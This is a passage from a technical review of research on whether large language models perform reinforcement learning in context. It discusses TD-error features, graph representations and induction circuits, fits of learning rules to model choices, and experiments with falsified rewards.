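where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues therefore suggest that the model infers the graph through a process resembling energy minimisation. They also proved that activations which minimise the energy, without all collapsing to the same point, produce a standard drawing of the graph called its spectral embedding.

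Every word in Demircan and colleagues' graph has the same number of neighbours, so the directions that minimise the energy are also the leading directions of the successor representation, because both come from the eigenvectors of $P$. Their plots of Llama's activations come to resemble plots of the successor representation, but energy minimisation predicts the same picture.

Arditi (2026) offers an even simpler account in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. An induction circuit predicts that whatever followed a word earlier will follow it again. Its previous-token heads copy information about each word into the position after it, and its induction heads use that information to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current word. In a random walk, such a prediction is always a valid move.

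On Park and colleagues' grid task, removing the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 90% to 40%, and removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut it to about 30%. Removing 32 other heads chosen at random left it at about 85%. The grid shape remained after removing the induction heads but not after removing the previous-token heads.

Arditi attributes the grid to previous-token heads mixing each word's activation with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour on the grid. To test this, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector $e_i$ and added the average of its neighbours' vectors. This step alone made the grid appear in the plot.

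Mixing neighbours multiplies the vectors by $I + P$, where $P$ is the transition matrix. Apart from the discount on $P$, these are the first two terms of the successor representation. Mixing could therefore make activations resemble the successor representation more than they resemble $P$, which lacks the term for the present word, even if the model computes no TD error.

One of Demircan and colleagues' findings is harder to explain this way. They trained a linear classifier to decode whether a word was a "bottleneck" linking two communities, and it worked on walks with different words. Mixing random vectors creates no common direction for bottlenecks, so Llama must represent something about them that carries over between walks. This might be as simple as how recently the surrounding words appeared. Arditi also acknowledges that previous-token heads are active from the start, while the grid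 shape appears only late in the walk.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that Llama-3.1-8B uses both induction and a representation of the whole graph. They interleaved walks on a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words, and found both shapes in separate directions of the activations. They then computed the average difference between grid and ring activations and added it to the activations in new ring contexts. This moved predictions about 45% of the way towards the grid, while adding random directions had almost no effect. A general signal for "grid" or "ring" therefore influences predictions, although adding it worked much less well for specific moves that the context had not shown.

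A model that has a map of the graph may still be unable to use it for a new purpose. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave walks to Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models. The models usually continued a walk correctly when it was part of their own response, but struggled when it was in the user's message and they had to answer afterwards. The graph was equally clear in their activations in both cases.

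In a second test, the models saw examples of a rule such as "move two cells down" and had to apply it to a new word. They answered about 40% correctly on a four-by-four grid. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. An agent that planned with a map from its context would need to apply moves from new locations in this way.

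### Other models and a missing circuit

Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. In all three tasks, features again correlated with TD errors and with Q-values or the successor representation. The paper reports lesion results only for Llama, so the evidence that a model uses these features comes from one model.

The replication also reveals a problem with the correlations, which can evidently occur even in a model that learns the task poorly. Both models played the two-step game less well than Llama, and Q-learning predicted their choices less well, yet their features matched the TD error about as closely. These features may be a by-product of reading rewards and states in order, or the models may compute TD errors without using them effectively.

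Researchers have also not traced how Llama would compute a TD error or use it to change a value, and Demircan and colleagues list this as an open question. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) did similar tracing for learning from labelled examples in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, using interventions to follow information through Gemma-2 2B in five tasks. Lower layers build a representation of each example, adjusted for the examples before it, and higher layers combine these into a representation of the task.

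Nobody appears to have published a comparable circuit for learning from rewards. For TD learning, researchers would have to find the heads that bring the next state's value to a transition, the step that subtracts the current state's value, and the heads that carry the resulting error to later visits. Patching could then test the whole chain. In the two-step game, replacing a small error at the apple with a large one should raise the value of the first pick that leads there and make Llama more likely to make that pick in the next episode.

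### Features for success and failure

Language models may also contain something like a value estimate for their own answers. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer to a problem would be correct. Probes that used less than 1% of the residual stream's coordinates did about as well as probes that used all of them. Xu and colleagues call this small set of coordinates "value neurons".

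Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of coordinates in a single early layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75% to an average of 20%. Zeroing random coordinates had almost no effect. They also tested factual questions while intervening on one layer, and accuracy hardly changed. They suggest that the neurons are specific to reward, but mathematics may also have suffered more because a long calculation gives small errors more chances to accumulate than a short factual answer does. They call the interventions preliminary and note that the chosen coordinates may simply be ones with unusually large activations.

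They also found "dopamine neurons", which track changes in the chance of success. After each paragraph of an answer, they had the model finish the answer several times and measured how often it was correct. If a paragraph raises this rate from 30% to 80%, the TD error is about 0.5. A probe could predict large changes in this rate from a similarly small set of coordinates. When they used the probe to choose among four candidate continuations at each paragraph, average accuracy across three models was 72%, compared with 66% for random choices.

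These TD errors serve a different purpose from those Demircan and colleagues looked for. The prompt contains no rewards, and the model doesn't have to update a value estimate for later attempts. A model can detect that its reasoning is going well without being able to learn from a record of successes and failures. Several of the models had also been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so text prediction alone may not have produced these features.

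When the prompt included rewards, some of the attention heads that Song and colleagues examined in Qwen3-32B attended more to high-reward responses, and others attended more to low-reward ones. A model could use these heads to imitate its successes and avoid its failures without computing TD errors.

### Uncertainty and exploration

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, used SAEs to study exploration in *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. Only 3,452 of 259,560 combinations work. They measured two motives for choosing an element. The first is uncertainty,

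$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e + 1}},$$

where $T$ is the number of trials so far and $t_e$ is how often the player has used element $e$. This has the same form as the bonus in an upper confidence bound. The second is empowerment, which measures how many further discoveries an element is likely to make possible. "Human" leads to 83 new elements, for example, and "alien" to only one.

In 500 trials, Llama 3.1 70B discovered 25 elements on average and GPT-4o discovered 35, compared with 42 for people. Both models relied on uncertainty and barely used empowerment. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, used both and discovered 177.

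In Llama 3.1 70B, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature most correlated with uncertainty was in layer 2 (0.73), and the one most correlated with empowerment was in layer 72 (0.55). The features that best predicted the model's choices were in layer 1. Pan and colleagues, whose title includes the words "too fast" for this reason, infer that the model settles on a choice before it has processed empowerment.

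The paper's own lesion experiment counts against the strong version of this claim. Removing the empowerment feature in layer 72 reduced the already small influence of empowerment on the model's choices, so the choice was not yet fixed at that layer. The early uncertainty feature also has a simpler explanation. The prompt lists every past trial, so the output of a layer that counts how often a word has appeared would closely match $U_e$.

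Removing the uncertainty feature made most of the model's moves invalid. The model evidently needs the feature to play, but too few valid moves remained to tell whether the feature also directs exploration. A milder test would change the feature for just one element, setting it to the value for an element the player has used more often, and check whether the model becomes less likely to choose the changed element.

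## Fitting reinforcement-learning models to language models' choices

The weights of many leading language models are secret, so outside researchers can't search their activations for TD errors or uncertainty signals. They can still record the models' choices and analyse them the way psychologists analyse people's. They choose a learning rule with a few unknown parameters, then find the values that make the observed choices most probable. Demircan and colleagues used this method to fit a Q-learning model to Llama's choices.

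### From choices to parameters

The usual starting point for bandits is the Rescorla–Wagner rule. It keeps a value $V(a)$ for each option and updates it after each reward $r$ from that option:

$$V(a) \leftarrow V(a) + \alpha\,[r - V(a)].$$

The bracket is the TD error for a task with no next state, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A common extension has one rate, $\alpha^+$, for positive errors and another, $\alpha^-$, for negative ones. A softmax then turns the values into choice probabilities,

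$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta V(b)}},$$

where the inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent favours the better option.

Suppose an option's estimated value starts at 0.5, and the option gives rewards of 1 and then 0. For a learner with a learning rate of 0.3 when the reward is above the estimate and 0.1 when it is below, the value rises to 0.65 and then falls to 0.585. For a learner with a single rate of 0.2, it rises to 0.6 and then falls to 0.48. If the alternative is worth 0.5 and $\beta = 5$, the first learner picks the option again with probability 0.60 and the second with probability 0.475.

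Maximum likelihood estimation means choosing the parameters that maximize the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all the observed choices. The search for them can stop at a solution that is only locally best. In *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) prove that the problem isn't convex, because the influence of an old reward depends on powers of the learning rate. They make it convex by requiring only that older rewards count less than newer ones.

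Extra parameters never make the best fit worse, so researchers penalise them. The Bayesian information criterion is

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln N - 2 \ln L,$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters, $N$ the number of choices and $L$ the likelihood, and lower is better. With 96 choices, a second learning rate has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 2.28. If the agent really had the two rates in the example, each choice like the one above would add only 0.034 on average, so it would take nearly 70 of them to justify the second rate. Another option is to fit the early choices and score the later ones. Aubert and colleagues point out that ordinary cross-validation doesn't suit learning data, because every choice depends on the ones before it.

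Before relying on fitted parameters, researchers can simulate agents with known parameters and check that the fit recovers them. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) similarly tests whether fitting can identify which model generated the data, using a task where people judge visual contrast. Fitting reliably identified the true model when the noise added after each decision was low or moderate.

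Recovery is harder when different parameter values predict the same choices. If two options start with a value of zero and one gives a reward of 1, the next choice depends only on $\alpha\beta$, so $\alpha = 0.1$ with $\beta = 5$ makes the same prediction as $\alpha = 0.2$ with $\beta = 2.5$. Longer records of choices can distinguish such pairs. But even perfect recovery shows only that the data could identify the parameters of an agent that follows the rule, not that a language model follows it.

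### Early findings

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 a written version of the two-step task and concluded that it relied on a model-based approach. In *CogBench* (2024), Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues ran 35 language models through seven psychology experiments. GPT-4 was significantly more model-based than people, and larger models were generally more model-based than smaller ones. But Akam and colleagues showed that agents that don't plan can also make choices that look model-based. *CogBench* also found that most of the best-known models beat people on a short bandit task while exploring very little.

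*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) studied how a language model learns from good and bad outcomes. Claude v1.3 visited four imaginary casinos 24 times each and chose between two slot machines on every visit. Each machine paid out either 25% or 75% of the time. Over 50 runs, the learning rates fitted to its choices averaged 0.87 for positive prediction errors (outcomes better than expected) and 0.10 for negative ones. People show the same bias, but less strongly.

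The asymmetry depended on how the prompt presented the outcomes. When the prompt also showed what the other machine would have paid, Claude learned more from that machine's bad results than from its good ones. In another version, the prompt attributed half of the choices in some blocks to "someone else". The fitted learning rates for Claude's own choices were 0.35 and 0.08, but a single rate was enough to fit the other player's choices.

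Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, asked whether language models judge a reward by its size or by how it compares with the alternative. They had earlier reported a bias toward relative value in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), using one task and two models. The later study used five tasks and four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, with 30 runs for each combination of task, model and prompt.

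In one task, the models learned about four pairs of machines, with average payoffs of \$15 and \$18, \$21 and \$24, \$27 and \$30, and \$33 and \$36. They then chose between machines from different pairs, without feedback. The \$21 machine is better than the \$18 machine, but it was the worse one in its own pair. The fitted rule mixes the two ways of valuing a reward:

$$v = (1-\omega)\,x_{\text{abs}} + \omega\,x_{\text{rel}}.$$

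Here $x_{\text{abs}}$ rescales the reward to between 0 and 1 across all rewards so far, and $x_{\text{rel}}$ does the same within the current pair. At average payoffs, the \$18 machine has $x_{\text{abs}} = 0.14$ and $x_{\text{rel}} = 1$, and the \$21 machine has $x_{\text{abs}} = 0.29$ and $x_{\text{rel}} = 0$. The two machines are valued equally at $\omega = 0.125$, and above that the learner prefers the \$18 machine, even though it pays less.

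Across all tasks and models, the fitted $\omega$ averaged 0.13 with a neutral prompt and 0.26 when the prompt stated which machine had paid more in each round. Adding these comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 75% to 82% but lowered it on new pairs from 77% to 73%. The larger bias is partly expected, since the second prompt states the relative value directly. The neutral prompt is therefore the better test, and it produced a significant bias in only two of the five tasks.

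The bias doesn't seem to require chat training. Gemma-7B, which was pretrained only on text, chose the machine with the higher relative value 91% of the time with the comparisons and 61% without them. An ideal agent would choose it 62.5% of the time.

### Newer models and extended reasoning

Later studies differ on whether language models learn quickly or slowly. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn by trial and error which decks of cards pay best. All the language models had higher fitted learning rates than people and chose more deterministically.

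*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) reports low learning rates in DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. Each model played 200 runs of a two-armed bandit per condition, with 100 trials in each run. When both arms had a 25% chance of reward, the average learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22. The models almost always started with the first arm, and at the strictest sampling setting they chose the same arm on at least 80% of trials in 90% to 97% of runs.

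The study attributes this stubbornness to slow learning and very deterministic choice. The fitted inverse temperature was almost exactly 5, the highest value the researchers allowed, but the rule can't explain the behaviour even at that limit. An arm that gives a reward 25% of the time has a value of about 0.25, so an agent with $\beta = 5$ would pick it over an arm with a value of 0 about 78% of the time. The agent should therefore switch on at least 22% of trials, whereas DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses. Either the limit was too low or the rule lacks a tendency to repeat choices. Wang, Ward and Zhang list such a tendency as a possible extension and acknowledge that their model may be misspecified.

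*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) measured how much better an alternative has to be before an agent abandons its current goal. Some models persist so strongly that researchers can't estimate this threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, tested models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with and without reasoning before answering. They fitted separate parameters for random exploration and for directed exploration, which favours uncertain options. Reasoning increased directed exploration, and in a two-armed bandit with fixed payoffs it brought the models up to human levels. In a four-armed bandit whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds, people still explored more effectively than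 the models.

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated gathering evidence from using it. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The agent presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, and then guesses which one is biased. The presses earn no reward, so the task tests evidence gathering and belief updating more than learning from reward.

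The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games, and people succeeded in about 61%. To find out why agents fell short, Guiomar and colleagues gave each agent's evidence to an ideal guesser. People lost 1.5 percentage points by pressing the wrong buttons and 5.8 by guessing badly from what they saw. Models with extended reasoning lost 5.1 points through their presses and 2.9 through their guesses. In the eight models tested at both low and high reasoning effort, higher effort cut the guessing loss by 10.9 points but the pressing loss by only 3.0.

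The fitted model starts from the exact Bayesian posterior and adds ways to depart from it. One parameter sets whether early or recent evidence counts for more, another adds a bonus for pressing the same button again, and a third, $\kappa$, sets how decisively the agent acts on its belief. With perfect memory and no bias towards particular buttons, the final guess follows

$$P(\text{guess } a) \propto p(a)^{\kappa},$$

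where $p(a)$ is the posterior probability that button $a$ is the biased one. After a single red from button A, that probability is 37.5%. An agent with $\kappa = 1$ then guesses A 37.5% of the time, and one with $\kappa = 10$ guesses it 99% of the time. Extended reasoning usually raised $\kappa$, made the weighting of evidence more even and reduced repetition.

This fit passed more checks than most. The parameters could be recovered from simulated data, although the memory parameter is hard to estimate for an agent that guesses almost at random. Simulated games also reproduced how the agents' choices followed the evidence, with a median error of 3.2 percentage points. The comparison on new choices was an easier test, because the baseline predicted choices only from how often each agent picked each button.

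Guiomar and colleagues also examined the activations of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. In an example game, the evidence shifted from favoring button C to favoring button A around round 11. With high reasoning effort, the activations moved from the region typical of choosing C to the one typical of choosing A, as the fit predicted. With low effort, they stayed near the C region. But the researchers defined these regions by the model's choices, so the move may show little more than a change in the model's choice.

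### Different rules, same choices

Even an excellent fit of the Rescorla–Wagner rule doesn't show that a model computes prediction errors. With a single learning rate, the rule gives the same value as a weighted average of past rewards:

$$V_n = (1-\alpha)^n V_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-k} r_k .$$

In the first example, this is $0.64 \times 0.5 + 0.16 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.48$, the same answer as before. An attention head that gives more weight to recent rewards could compute this sum directly from the record, without updating a running estimate.

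A tendency to repeat choices can also look like asymmetric learning. If the learner with a single rate of 0.2 adds a bonus of 0.525 to $\beta V$ for the option it chose last, it picks that option again with probability 0.60, the same as the learner with two rates.

A habit of repeating choices could explain all three of Schubert and colleagues' results. An agent tends to stay on the same machine if it has a low learning rate for losses, or if it learns about the other machine mainly from that machine's bad results. When someone else makes the choice, the model has no choice of its own to repeat, and the asymmetry disappears. They acknowledge that another process could produce the pattern, but note that experiments with people have not supported such alternatives. None of the rules compared in the study had a separate term for repetition.

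Hayes and colleagues faced a related problem, in that a rule with two learning rates and no relative values reproduced part of the relative value bias. It probably did so because it tends to repeat choices and the language models had mostly chosen the better machine in each pair. The rule did not reproduce the full bias, so Hayes and colleagues have better grounds for including relative value than the overlap alone would suggest.

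Researchers could separate repetition from asymmetric learning by reordering the choices in the record so that a different option comes last, while keeping each option's rewards in the same order. The learning rule gives the same values for both versions, but a repetition bonus would move to the new last choice.

Small transformers that Schubert and colleagues trained for reward on the same kinds of task give another reason for doubt. These networks also showed the asymmetry. The researchers take this as evidence that the asymmetry is a rational strategy, since networks trained this way should be close to Bayes-optimal. But a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior on an arm's payoff changes its estimate by $(r - V)/(n+3)$ after $n$ earlier pulls, which gives equal weight to better and worse outcomes than expected. If the networks update this way, the fitted asymmetry must come from something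 else. One candidate is the shrinking step size, which reduces the effect of late losses. A rule with constant rates could fit that reduced effect with a low $\alpha^-$.

The fitted inverse temperature, $\beta$, can also be misleading. Schubert and Hayes both set the sampling temperature to zero, so the language models' choices involved almost no randomness. A low fitted $\beta$ in such an experiment would mostly mean that the rule predicts the choices poorly.

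More complex rules can include several of these explanations at once. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), the program fitted to Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves in a repeated game has ten parameters, including separate learning rates for wins and losses, a bonus for repeating a move and a learning rate for a model of the opponent. The separate bonus means that repetition doesn't have to be fitted with a learning rate, but the additional parameters can also compensate for each other more easily.

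The parameters also depend on the prompt as well as the model. Adding comparisons doubled the average $\omega$, and Hayes and colleagues' models also favoured whichever machine the prompt listed first. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), explicitly warning models about misleading option names and instructing them to explore made them try significantly more options, though the size of the effect varied widely between models, topics and naming schemes. A learning rate from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how the same model would behave under different wording.

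### Models trained to predict people

Some language models predict human choices because researchers trained them to. The best known is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. If Centaur learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones, the simplest explanation would be that the people in its training data did too. Its success at predicting human choices is therefore weak evidence about how a language model without this fine-tuning learns from its own rewards.

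Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than acting like that person. If someone repeats 90% of their choices, a model that always assigns a 90% probability to repetition has an average log loss of 0.33, less than half that of a coin flip, without using the rewards. If the same model made its own choices, it would stay with a bad option for about ten trials at a time, regardless of the rewards.

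Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on predicting another learner's choices and on making its own. One option was rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated Rescorla–Wagner learner better than the original Llama did. But when each model made its own choices, Centaur adapted less well to the swap and in some runs never switched, so fine-tuning had apparently made it worse at learning from its own rewards.

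Centaur-style models use more than past choices. Earlier studies had found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when the prompt included little more than the choice history, but each study covered only four experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on the same data and removed different parts of the prompt. Hiding the content of the stimuli and feedback while keeping the choices erased 75.7% of what the models had learned and left them worse than chance, though part of that drop may have occurred because the prompts were unlike any in training.

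Oh and Gobet argue that these models are not theories of cognition, because they don't explain how a person arrives at a choice. They suggest using the models to estimate how predictable behaviour is, so that researchers can see how far a simpler theory falls short.

Such a model can also learn about a particular person from context. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected choices from 591 people who each did several tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's behaviour in one task from their record in another. It predicted behaviour more accurately than Centaur, and probes could decode people's general tendencies from its activations. The rewards in that record are evidence of how the person learns. To find out how the model itself learns from rewards, researchers would have to let it make choices and receive the payoffs, as Namazova and colleagues did with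 Centaur.

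## How far these accounts reach for large language models

The table compares the TD constructions with a deployed language model that receives its earlier answers and their scores as text.

| | TD constructions | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One transition per column | A score of a few characters after an answer of perhaps hundreds of tokens |
| Features | Given in advance | The model has to work them out from the text |
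| Layers | Linear or specially adapted softmax attention, often with the same weights in every layer | Many softmax layers with different weights, and feed-forward networks between them |
| Training | Value estimates on random tasks | Text prediction, then further rounds that often include reinforcement learning |

Early layers could bridge one of these gaps by gathering a short transition into one token, for example with previous-token heads. The gap in training is harder to judge. Text prediction trains a model to learn from rewards only where the text shows someone doing so. Later reinforcement learning could encourage this more directly, depending on the format. If a model gets several scored attempts at each problem and training maximises their total score, the setup is essentially RL² with a language model. The model gains nothing by learning to use earlier scores if every problem allows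 only one attempt.

### The dispute over gradient descent

Researchers have already argued over a similar inference from small networks to language models, for prompts that contain examples with correct answers instead of rewards. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) presents a construction by which linear attention performs gradient descent, evidence that small trained networks use it, and the hypothesis that language models learn through similar mechanisms. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, a researcher working on this hypothesis acknowledges studying it in toy settings and not in language models.

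Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the evidence doesn't transfer to large language models. One of their objections is that the constructed weights are far sparser than real ones. At the size of LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero. The TD construction would be about as sparse. But this objection is weaker than it looks, because rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would fill in the zeros without changing what the network computes.

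Their objection about order is stronger. Gradient descent on a batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, while LLaMA-7B's predictions change with the order. One reply is that causal attention makes the construction perform online gradient descent, which depends on order and may never reach the best solution, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). However, Shen and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B was more sensitive to order than two common variants of gradient descent.

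They also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same examples they had used as prompts, and the two methods changed the model's predictions in different ways. On a news-classification task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%, roughly what prompting achieved with far fewer. This is good evidence that prompting isn't equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. It is weaker evidence on whether prompting trains a small learner inside the activations, because there are too many possible sub-models to test. The same would be true of TD, whose coefficients $w$ aren't among the network's weights.

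Later comparisons haven't settled the dispute. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compared three language models with simple classifiers trained on the examples in each prompt. The models' predictions agreed slightly more with a nearest-neighbour classifier than with logistic regression, which stood in for gradient descent. But each prompt contained only the nearest examples, so the nearest-neighbour classifier returned their most common label, and the models may just favour common labels too. On film reviews, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples while both classifiers stayed below 75%, so it must have relied heavily on its earlier training.

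Another line of work describes the effect of a prompt as a change in the weights. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, proved that this description can be exact for modern architectures. Let $z$ be the vector that enters a feed-forward network without the prompt, and $z_C$ the vector that enters it with the prompt. Changing the first weight matrices by

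$$\Delta W = \frac{W(z_C - z)\,z^\top}{\lVert z\rVert^2}$$

makes them respond to $z$ as they originally did to $z_C$. A further adjustment makes the output of the whole layer match.

This equivalence holds for almost any prompt. One test used a request for a Mars weather forecast, which contains no examples or rewards to learn from. Researchers can calculate the weight change only after running the model with the prompt, and they have to recalculate it for every token. *Learning without training* (2025) explains that the hardware never performs these updates. The equivalence is therefore no evidence that a model runs gradient descent or TD.

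### What happens when the rewards are false

*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether Qwen-3.5-9B learns from rewards by falsifying or removing them. The researchers gave the model its earlier attempts at programming problems and at ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, with scores that were true, inverted, random or missing. The model did clearly better with earlier attempts than without them, but random or missing scores worked about as well as true ones, and inverted scores did little harm. With 40 tasks per benchmark, the researchers couldn't exclude a small benefit from true scores.

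Improvement under false rewards doesn't rule out reinforcement learning. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines models that improve when researchers train their weights on random rewards. This training is reinforcement learning even though the rewards contain no information about the task. The small benefit from true scores is better evidence against in-context reinforcement learning.

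Kwon and colleagues also tested six models with a fixed set of five attempts per problem, for 360 model-problem pairs. Attempts with true scores helped in 147 pairs, but true scores beat both random and inverted scores in only 14. If scores made no difference and results never tied, true scores would still come first in about a third of the 147 pairs, or 49. The much lower count suggests that many results tied. It is therefore less informative than it seems, because a problem that a model solves equally well in every condition can't reveal an effect of reward.

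Their copying measurements are more revealing. When Qwen-3.5-9B was shown ten attempts without scores, the share of its programs that matched one of those attempts rose from 16.3% to 34.3%. The next table shows how often it reproduced the worst and best attempts.

| What the model received | Reproduced the worst attempt | Reproduced the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
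| Attempts with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The scores shifted copying in the right direction, and inverting an attempt's score shifted it back. Kwon and colleagues estimated that reward had about 14% as much effect as showing an attempt, but that figure comes from the log-probability of the worst attempt. For the best attempt, showing it raised the copying rate by 0.7 percentage points, and the scores raised it by another 1.2.

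An attempt's position in the list affected copying more than its score did. Moving the best attempt to the end raised its copying rate to at least 13%, while moving the worst there raised its rate to only 3.2%. The model evidently distinguished the two, though it may have done so from the code rather than the scores.

### Evidence that models do use rewards

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, reach a more favourable conclusion. In their construction, attention weights each earlier answer's embedding $y_i$ by its score $r_i$, which moves the hidden state by

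$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,y_i,$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $N$ the number of answers. If the scores are measured from their average and the output layer is very simple, this matches an update of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. With scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, for example, the hidden state moves away from the first answer and towards the third.

They then gave five open-weight models eight scored answers per prompt. On reading and mathematics tasks, answers with higher scores gained more probability, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.74. The correlations fell to about zero when the researchers shuffled the scores.

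However, the prompts listed the answers from the lowest score to the highest. If the answers stayed in place when the scores were shuffled, shuffling also broke the link between score and position, so the correlation would vanish even if position were its only cause. Kwon and colleagues didn't use this ordering, and they found the opposite pattern. Including an attempt with its true score raised the log-probability of the worst attempt by 0.36 per token, compared with 0.17 for the best.

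Kaneko and Baldwin found better evidence by setting the activations at the score tokens to zero. This weakened the correlation most in the late layers, where attention also followed the scores most closely. Position alone doesn't explain this. The models therefore seem to use the scores, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how much the scores improve the next answer.

Song and colleagues tested whether rewards could teach a model something it didn't know. They asked it to write abstracts for papers published after its training data ended, and scored each attempt by how much of the real abstract's wording it contained. The scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while those from independent sampling and written self-criticism soon levelled off. This is promising evidence of learning, although writing longer abstracts can also raise the score. Repeating the test with inverted scores and a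 fixed length would show how much the model learned from the rewards.

The reward format and the model may matter too. In ScienceWorld, inverted rewards did more harm when Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers with words ranging from "failure" to "success". They tested open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and smaller versions of commercial models, so their results may not hold for the largest models.

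### Recognising a task or learning it

Earlier attempts can help a model even when the scores attached to them do not. On one programming benchmark, Kwon and colleagues rearranged the lines of earlier programs or mixed lines from different ones, and most of the mixed programs no longer ran. The model still scored about as well as with intact attempts (0.24 to 0.25), whereas attempts at other problems reduced its score to 0.12. The attempts may therefore have helped the model retrieve relevant code it had already learned.

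Task recognition can also look like learning from reward. Suppose a network trains only on bandits whose arms give a reward 20% or 80% of the time, and is then tested on arms that give one 60% and 70% of the time. If it matches each arm to a familiar type, it will soon treat both as 80% arms and have no basis for choosing between them, whereas a network that averages rewards will eventually choose the better arm.

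In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found that the diversity of the training data affects which mechanism develops. They trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences from random ten-state Markov chains, without rewards. With fewer than about 94 training chains, the network stored the chains in its weights and learned to recognise which one had produced a sequence. It recognised the chain by averaging information about successive pairs of states into a "task vector". Copying this vector from one sequence into another made the network predict according to the first sequence's chain.

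With more chains, the network developed an induction circuit, which also works for unfamiliar chains. Between about 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains, it first used this general method, then switched to recognition with longer training. The lower threshold depends partly on which circuit develops faster. It roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the induction circuit's development and rose tenfold when they gave the network the chain's identity.

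These thresholds don't transfer to language models, because their training text has no clear number of tasks. The thresholds do suggest that the same model might recognise some tasks and learn others. Recognising a task and learning one aren't entirely separate, though, because the task vectors encoded a posterior over the known chains, which makes this kind of recognition Bayesian updating with a narrow prior.

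### One TD update per generated step

Depth is less of a constraint if a model can write down intermediate results and read them again. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* analyzes this approach for TD with a single layer of linear attention. The prompt lists the transitions, followed by a column containing the initial coefficients, $w_0 = 0$. At each step, the layer updates the latest coefficients, $w_k$, as Liang and Lai's SARSA layer does, but with states in place of state–action pairs. The network then appends the result, $w_{k+1}$, as a new column and uses it for the next update. The earlier coefficient columns stay in the prompt but contribute nothing because their feature entries are zero. In the two-state loop between A and B, with a step size of 1, the first three generated columns contain the same value estimates that a deep network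 computes in its first three layers.

The main theorem bounds the error after $k$ steps:

$$\mathcal L(w_k) \le c\,\Big[\big(1-\tfrac{\alpha\mu}{2}\big)^k \mathcal L(w_0) + \varepsilon^2\Big].$$

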